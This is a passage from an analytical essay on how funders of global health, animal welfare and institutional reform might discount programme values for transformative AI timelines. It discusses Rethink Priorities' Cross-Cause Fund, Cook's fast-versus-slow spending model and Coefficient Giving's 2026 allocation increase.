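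Few reforms would do that. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that their measure counts countries such as Bangladesh and Nepal as democracies in 2010, although they still struggled with corruption and political patronage. If reform raised the chance of sharing by ten points, its expected value on the broad forecast would rise from 96 to 141 points and the late-world share would fall from 90% to 61%, so late worlds would still contribute most of the value.

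The case is stronger for institutions in the countries that build AI. The United States and China have more than 90% of the computing power for the most advanced models, according to Rethink Priorities, so their laws and regulators may affect people everywhere. A reform in either country could pass either threshold even if it did little for that country's growth.

Defending an existing democracy also has an advantage over creating a new one, because the institution is already in place. Acemoglu and colleagues find that reversals cut income by about as much as democratisations raise it. Preventing a reversal in 2027 would therefore be worth 354 points if AI changed nothing, and the thresholds on the broad forecast would fall to 270 and 740. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord recommended that governments both hedge against early AI and build institutions and treaties that may take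 many years.

### Will the institution last?

The evidence that institutions persist is strong for ordinary times. Rethink Priorities cites research showing that the parts of Peru where colonial rulers forced people to work in the mines are still significantly poorer today. Narita and Sudo's method relies on this persistence, since it requires that the conditions colonists met centuries ago still predict how democratic a country is. These patterns lasted even through industrialisation.

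But the same history contains the best argument on the other side. European conquest swept away existing institutions, and regions that were rich in 1500 are often poor now. The institutions that lasted were the ones the conquerors put in place. Persistence also makes bad institutions hard to reform, so anyone who relies on it to raise their estimate of reform's value after transformative AI arrives should lower their estimate of the chance that outside support succeeds.

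Institutions are already weakening in many places. Rethink Priorities reports that the rule of law declined in 68% of the countries that the World Justice Project surveyed in 2025, up from 57% a year earlier. AI may speed this up by making minerals more valuable, because rulers with mineral income have less need of taxpayers' consent. After Myanmar's coup in 2021, a boom in rare earth mining for Chinese chipmakers helped finance the military government.

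Rethink Priorities mostly leaves superintelligence aside, so its account best fits AI that spreads gradually. It is less informative about a sudden transition, in which a new democracy's courts and elections might no longer control anything important. Even without AI, if each reform had a 2% chance of reversal every year, only about 83% of the reforms made in 2032 would still stand in 2041. A cautious evaluator might therefore give an institution some value after transformative AI arrives, but well short of 350 points unless the institution has a specific role in governing AI.

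### Where law and culture are the obstacle

People who expect AI to solve today's problems usually have technical problems in mind. Many causes also need money, a change in the law and public acceptance, and meeting one of these needs doesn't guarantee meeting the others. The farms, companies and officials that oppose a reform will have AI too, whereas nobody uses AI to defend a disease like malaria. Even AI used to advance a reform might have to obey laws that stand in the way.

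Political work can be more valuable when AI arrives early. Suppose researchers have a 20% chance of finding a cure for a disease without AI, and the government has a 30% chance of delivering a cure if one is found. Reform that raises the chance of delivery to 40% adds two percentage points to the chance of ending the disease. If AI makes finding a cure certain, the same reform adds ten. Controls on the ingredients for biological weapons, or a law against a cruel farming technology that AI is about to make cheap, could gain value in the same way.

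AI might also remove the political obstacle, for instance by making a solution so cheap that opposition fades. That seems more likely for a new medicine than for an honest tax office. Rethink Priorities points out that AI can't make a tax authority effective if nobody is willing to enforce the law against powerful people. A government may therefore acquire the tools of good administration without changing how it behaves. In South Korea and Taiwan, officials had close ties to private firms but could resist capture by them, and building the trust this required took decades. It isn't obvious that AI would shorten the process, so a state that has already built such institutions could keep its advantage after AI arrives.

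### Health systems instead of single programmes

Donors can also build state capacity in a narrower field, such as health. *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions*, from the think tank Center for Global Development, proposes that philanthropists choose committed governments and fund their health systems instead of paying for one disease at a time. Institutions can keep working after donors leave, whereas programmes for a single disease stop when the money stops, as the closure of the American aid agency USAID showed.

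CGD estimates that a hypothetical clinic in a poor country would save 117 years of healthy life per $1,000 if it offered the four most cost-effective treatments across all diseases, but 52 if it offered only the four best HIV treatments. If the first clinic took five years to set up, its 2.25-fold advantage would justify the delay on the broad forecast, where the break-even multiple is 1.3, but not on the short forecast, where it is 3.6.

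The most durable part of the plan is also the cheapest, at $50 million a year. Donors would help about 30 countries set up agencies that decide which treatments public money should buy. CGD assumes that half the countries fail and that the rest match India's agency, which returned nine dollars for every dollar spent. That would yield about $270 million a year, a fivefold return. The estimate depends on both assumptions, and the author has managed the network behind this approach for many years.

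If a donor pays now and the benefits arrive evenly from 2032 to 2051, the agencies keep 47% of their value on the broad forecast and 12% on the short one, so the fivefold return falls to about 2.5 and 0.65 respectively. The larger part of the plan, $2.5 billion a year added directly to the health budgets of six to ten poor countries, hardly depends on AI's timing because it buys care in the year the money arrives. CGD estimates that this part costs about $200 per year of healthy life, which it admits is more than bed nets cost.

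Outlasting their donors doesn't guarantee that these agencies will last beyond transformative AI, but the case that they will is stronger than for most programmes. India's agency completed only 30 assessments in four years for 1.4 billion people, mainly because it had too few analysts, and AI could do much of their work. If AI also produces many new treatments, governments will still have to choose among them, and countries with competent agencies will be better able to.

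## How funders have put the estimate into practice

A funder has to divide a budget among many programmes, and nobody has yet published a budget based on year-by-year calculations for each of them. Funders use shortcuts instead. One has applied a single percentage cut to its estimates of the value of everything outside AI, a 2022 model divides money between fast and slow programmes, and the largest recent funding decision was based on judgement.

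### One discount for every cause

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its researchers estimate how much good each fund would do with extra money, in each of six future periods and under eight attitudes to risk. They then score every fund under 14 worldviews, which differ on, for example, how much weight to give a hen's suffering or the far future. The model allocates an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's score as it receives money. Philosophers disagree about how to combine conflicting moral views, so the launch version averaged the results of nine methods. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000.

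The launch version accounts for AI by cutting the score of every fund that doesn't work on AI risk. The default cut was 40%. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, said in the comments that it covered both an AI catastrophe and the chance that AI would make other work pointless. Davis had informally asked several people, some of them at AI labs, what discount seemed right, then chose 40% using personal judgement.

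A 40% cut is exactly right for a programme whose single payoff has a 60% chance of coming before the cut-off. The table shows when that payoff would fall, and how long an even stream of benefits would have to last to lose the same 40%. Both assume no discounting and no benefits after the cut-off.

| Forecast | Single payoff after | Even stream lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 months | 2 years |
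| Broad | 9 years | 21 years |
| Late | 24 years | just over 50 years |

On the broad forecast, a 40% cut is reasonable for a programme that pays off in the mid-2030s. It is too large for bed nets, which lose 15–18% of their value on that forecast, and too small for cage-free pledges, which lose 54%. Because the fund cuts both by the same proportion, its adjustment for AI doesn't change their relative value. The year-by-year calculation makes nets about 1.8 times as attractive relative to pledges as they were before accounting for AI.

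Rethink Priorities had already divided each fund's impact into periods, so it could have applied a survival probability to each period instead. The next table gives the average survival probability in four of the six periods.

| Years from now | Short | Broad | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 53% | 94% | 97% |
| 5–9 | 22% | 69% | 89% |
| 10–19 | 12% | 46% | 77% |
| 20–99 | 6% | 19% | 32% |

Under the broad forecast, a fund that does half its good in the first period and half in the second keeps 82% of its value, while one whose benefits all come after year 20 keeps 19%. The flat cut gives both 60%, which misjudges their relative value by a factor of more than four. Davis thought the most important improvement would be to make separate estimates for different causes and periods, and cared less about the exact percentage.

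The size of the cut made little difference to the allocation. One commenter doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare given AI progress. Davis replied that raising the cut to 90% would not substantially change the animal share or send much more money to AI. The total for catastrophic risks would fall, probably because the cut also applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

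Little money moves between a 40% cut and a 90% cut, even though the larger cut makes AI work six times as attractive, relative to everything else, as the smaller one does. A worldview could prefer another fund by too wide a margin for the cut to matter. If it scores an animal fund at 50 and an AI fund at 1, the animal fund still wins with a score of 30 after a 40% cut or 5 after a 90% cut. Some worldviews are also averse to long shots, and five of the 14, with 30% of the total weight, ignore any benefit more than a century away, which removes most of the value of preventing extinction. Davis's result shows that this portfolio depends more on moral views than on a flat AI discount. It doesn't show how the portfolio would respond to discounts that differed between funds.

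Rethink Priorities also lets donors set the cut with a slider in Donor Compass, its public version of the model. One user complained that 0% and 100% were clear but 20% and 50% were not. Defining the setting as a survival probability for a stated year would give the values in between a clear meaning.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now replaces the flat cut with a separate AI multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI would make the fund's work more effective, and treats extinction risk separately. A retained value from the year-by-year calculation could serve as the multiplier. On the broad forecast, with extinction left out, it would be 0.46 for cage-free pledges and nearly 0.9 for bed nets. Each worldview also sets a "wash-out" factor for each period, in case a fund's effects fade or the future is smaller than expected. Lowering both the later factors and the multiplier because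 of AI would count AI twice. Rethink Priorities says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it is still preparing a detailed analysis of how sensitive the allocation is to its inputs.

### A model of fast and slow spending

Cook's model, in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, does use the whole forecast. Let M be the funder's money, x the yearly spending on fast programmes, y the yearly spending on slow ones, and B the stock of benefits that past slow programmes are still producing. Money grows at the interest rate r and shrinks as the funder spends it:

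Yearly change in M = r × M − x − y

Slow spending adds to the stock of benefits, which fades at a rate λ:

Yearly change in B = c × yᵃ − λ × B

The good done each year, weighted by the chance that it still counts, is

[(q × x)ᵇ + B] × (probability that AGI has not arrived) × (discount for other risks)

Here c and q measure how effective the two kinds of spending are. The exponents a and b are below 1, so each extra pound does less good than the last. The model finds the yearly spending on each kind that produces the most good in total.

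Cook adds a term for the chance that the funder learns a year ahead that AGI is coming and spends everything left on fast programmes. Diminishing returns limit what this achieves. If four times the money does twice the good, spending twenty years' budget in one year does only about 4.5 times as much good as an ordinary year's spending.

In Cook's main example, money grows at 5% a year, the discount for other risks is 3%, and there is a 50% chance of a warning. AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. Fast programmes do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year but a quarter as much over the long run. So if a slow programme does one unit of good in its first year, it does twenty in total, while a fast one does five. The slow programme reaches twenty if the good it does falls by 5% each year.

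A simplified version, which ignores interest and the warning, shows how the forecast affects the choice. It adds up the slow programme's benefits, counting the first year in full and reducing later years for the 5% fade, the 3% discount and the survival probability. The last column again assumes that four times the money does twice the good.

| Timeline | Value of the slow programme, in units | Slow ÷ fast | Share of spending on fast programmes |
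|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.7 | 2.5 | 13% |
| Late forecast | 10.4 | 2.1 | 19% |
| Cook, 50% by 2040 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 24% |
| Broad forecast | 8.2 | 1.6 | 27% |
| Cook, 50% by 2030 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 36% |
| Short forecast | 3.6 | 0.7 | 66% |

Cook's second example, with a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and 75% by 2040, raises the share of spending on fast programmes from 24% to 36%. The fast programme is more cost-effective at equal spending only under the short forecast, and even then a third of the money goes to slow programmes because the first pounds spent on them do so much good.

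Cook's model therefore captures something the flat cut misses, but it has only two kinds of programme. Cook assumes that slow programmes produce nothing after AGI, because everyone may then be rich or dead. A bed net fits neither kind, because it works quickly but much of its value lies in the later lives of the children it saves. To count those years, the model would need a value for each programme after AGI arrives. Cook also assumes that opportunities to do good never change, so AI can't make a programme cheaper or the problem smaller before AGI arrives. Cook calls the treatment of other risks "slapdash" and admits that squeezing the forecast into a finite period introduces an artificial jump.

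When the post appeared, one reader said that most funders in these fields surely thought AGI this century was unlikely enough to ignore. The reader also found it close to parody that someone convinced AGI was near would respond by funding pain relief instead of helping to prepare for AGI. Cook answered that these causes were worthwhile in their own right and predicted that the idea would become more palatable as AGI got closer. By 2026, a very large funder was citing AI as one reason for spending faster.

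### Spending faster on judgement

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) calls this a one-off surge. The main reason is that Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the coming years, both from other donors and from Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of its grants. It would rather save lives now, while that is cheaper, than compete later for the same opportunities. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums well. But the expected money depends on volatile assets and may never appear.

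Coefficient Giving has also halved its minimum standard for global health grants. A dollar must now do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The previous figure was $2,000. Coefficient Giving estimates that the new standard equals about 4.5 times the value of cash transfers in GiveWell's units, compared with GiveWell's standard of 6.

Transformative AI is a secondary reason for Coefficient Giving's extra $825 million. If people handle it safely, it could make the world so much richer that there is less need for global health giving later, so a fixed sum should be spent sooner. Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about AI timelines, and the announcement doesn't say how much of the increase is due to AI. A third reason is that Good Ventures has long preferred to spend quickly.

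A rough calculation suggests how much the prospect of transformative AI could, on its own, affect when a funder should spend. Waiting a year earns interest, 5% in Cook's example, but risks AI arriving and removing the need. On the broad forecast, AI's yearly chance of arriving averages 5.6% over the next twelve years, which roughly cancels the interest. On the late forecast it is about 1.7%, so waiting is better. On the short forecast it is 50% in 2027 alone, so the funder should hurry. But if the need outlasted AI's arrival by ten years, the lag Coefficient Giving expects for poor economies, a funder able to spend its pot within a decade would have no reason to hurry because of AI, unless it feared a catastrophe or expected AI to cure the relevant diseases much earlier.

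Other advisers think AI is a reason to save. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill discusses holding money until it can pay for AI systems to do research on demand, for example on pandemic defences. He suggested in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues for 30–50%, partly on the grounds that philanthropic funding will grow faster than returns on AI investments. Both views can be consistent with Coefficient Giving's, because a donor may expect bed nets to become less necessary and AI-related work to become a better buy, a difference that a single pace of spending would hide.

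The shape of the forecast also affects the pace of giving. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* finds that a Pareto distribution, which puts more of the probability early, leads to larger initial donations than a log-normal one. It recommends recalculating before each donation, since every year without transformative AI changes the odds.

### Paying for work that needs AI to arrive

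A month before the increase, Coefficient Giving invited proposals for work on global health in a world transformed by AI. *Coefficient Giving RFP* (Mousa, 2026) describes several possible futures. AI might compress decades of medical research into a few years, so that regulators and distribution become the main obstacles. It might speed up drug design but not clinical trials. It might produce explosive growth whose gains don't reach the poor, or automate the office work that poor countries hoped to export.

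The grants usually last two years and range from under $100,000 to $10 million. Examples include a quarterly tracker of AI's effects on outsourcing jobs and early work on an institution to bring AI's benefits to poor people. The call excludes work on extinction risk and projects that simply use AI in health, education or farming, because Coefficient Giving funds both elsewhere.

Unlike deworming, such projects produce most of their value after AI arrives, but they have to be ready in time. Suppose a project is useful only if AI arrives after the work is finished and by 2050. If the work takes two years, the chance of this is 61% on the broad forecast, 38% on the short one and 37% on the late one. If it takes five years, as building clinical trial capacity might, the chances fall to 45%, 22% and 32%. The broad forecast gives the highest chance in both cases because it puts more probability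 in the middle years. A flat discount for AI would lower the estimated value of these projects, although they are worthless without AI.

### Are other grantmakers too slow?

*Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026) argues that most funders outside AI and other catastrophic risks still plan as if their fields will stay much the same. Conrad, who makes grants for alternative proteins, puts the chance of AGI or transformative AI in the next one to six years at 50% or more, and is about 70% confident in some version of the argument. Conrad thinks grantmakers are preparing well for a possible surge of money from AI wealth, but not for what AI would do to the problems they work on. Conrad compares this to the 2024 US election. Donald Trump had roughly even odds of winning, yet most global health and climate funders were unprepared when his administration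 dismantled USAID and much of the climate legislation.

Conrad wants funders to work on the obstacles that would remain if research sped up, such as the regulation of cultivated meat. Conrad also expects each field to contain neglected projects that would do 10 to 100 times as much good as the field's usual minimum if AI came soon.

The calculation supports part of Conrad's case. A project that takes two years to prepare and is useful only if AI arrives in the three years after that has a 16% chance of being useful on both the short and the broad forecast. The chance is no higher on the short forecast because so much of its probability is on AI arriving before the project is ready. At 16%, the project would need to be about six times as good as the usual minimum, and even the bottom of Conrad's range is enough. On the late forecast the chance is under 5%, and the project would need to be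 about 22 times as good. Conrad's case therefore doesn't require very short timelines, but it does require that projects this good exist, and Conrad gives only rough examples.

One reader found it strange for grantmakers to adopt short timelines and not consider moving to AI work. Conrad agreed that they should consider it, but had written the post for those who don't plan to switch. Many have expertise in their own fields, and AI funders might do better to hire people from AI organisations. Another reader replied that these grantmakers might still do something more useful for AI than make grants elsewhere, especially if those grants draw other donors away from AI safety. A third thought Conrad's strongest point was the emphasis on projects worth funding whether AI comes early or late. Those projects are also the easiest to justify to a board whose members disagree about timelines, as Coefficient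 Giving's leaders do.
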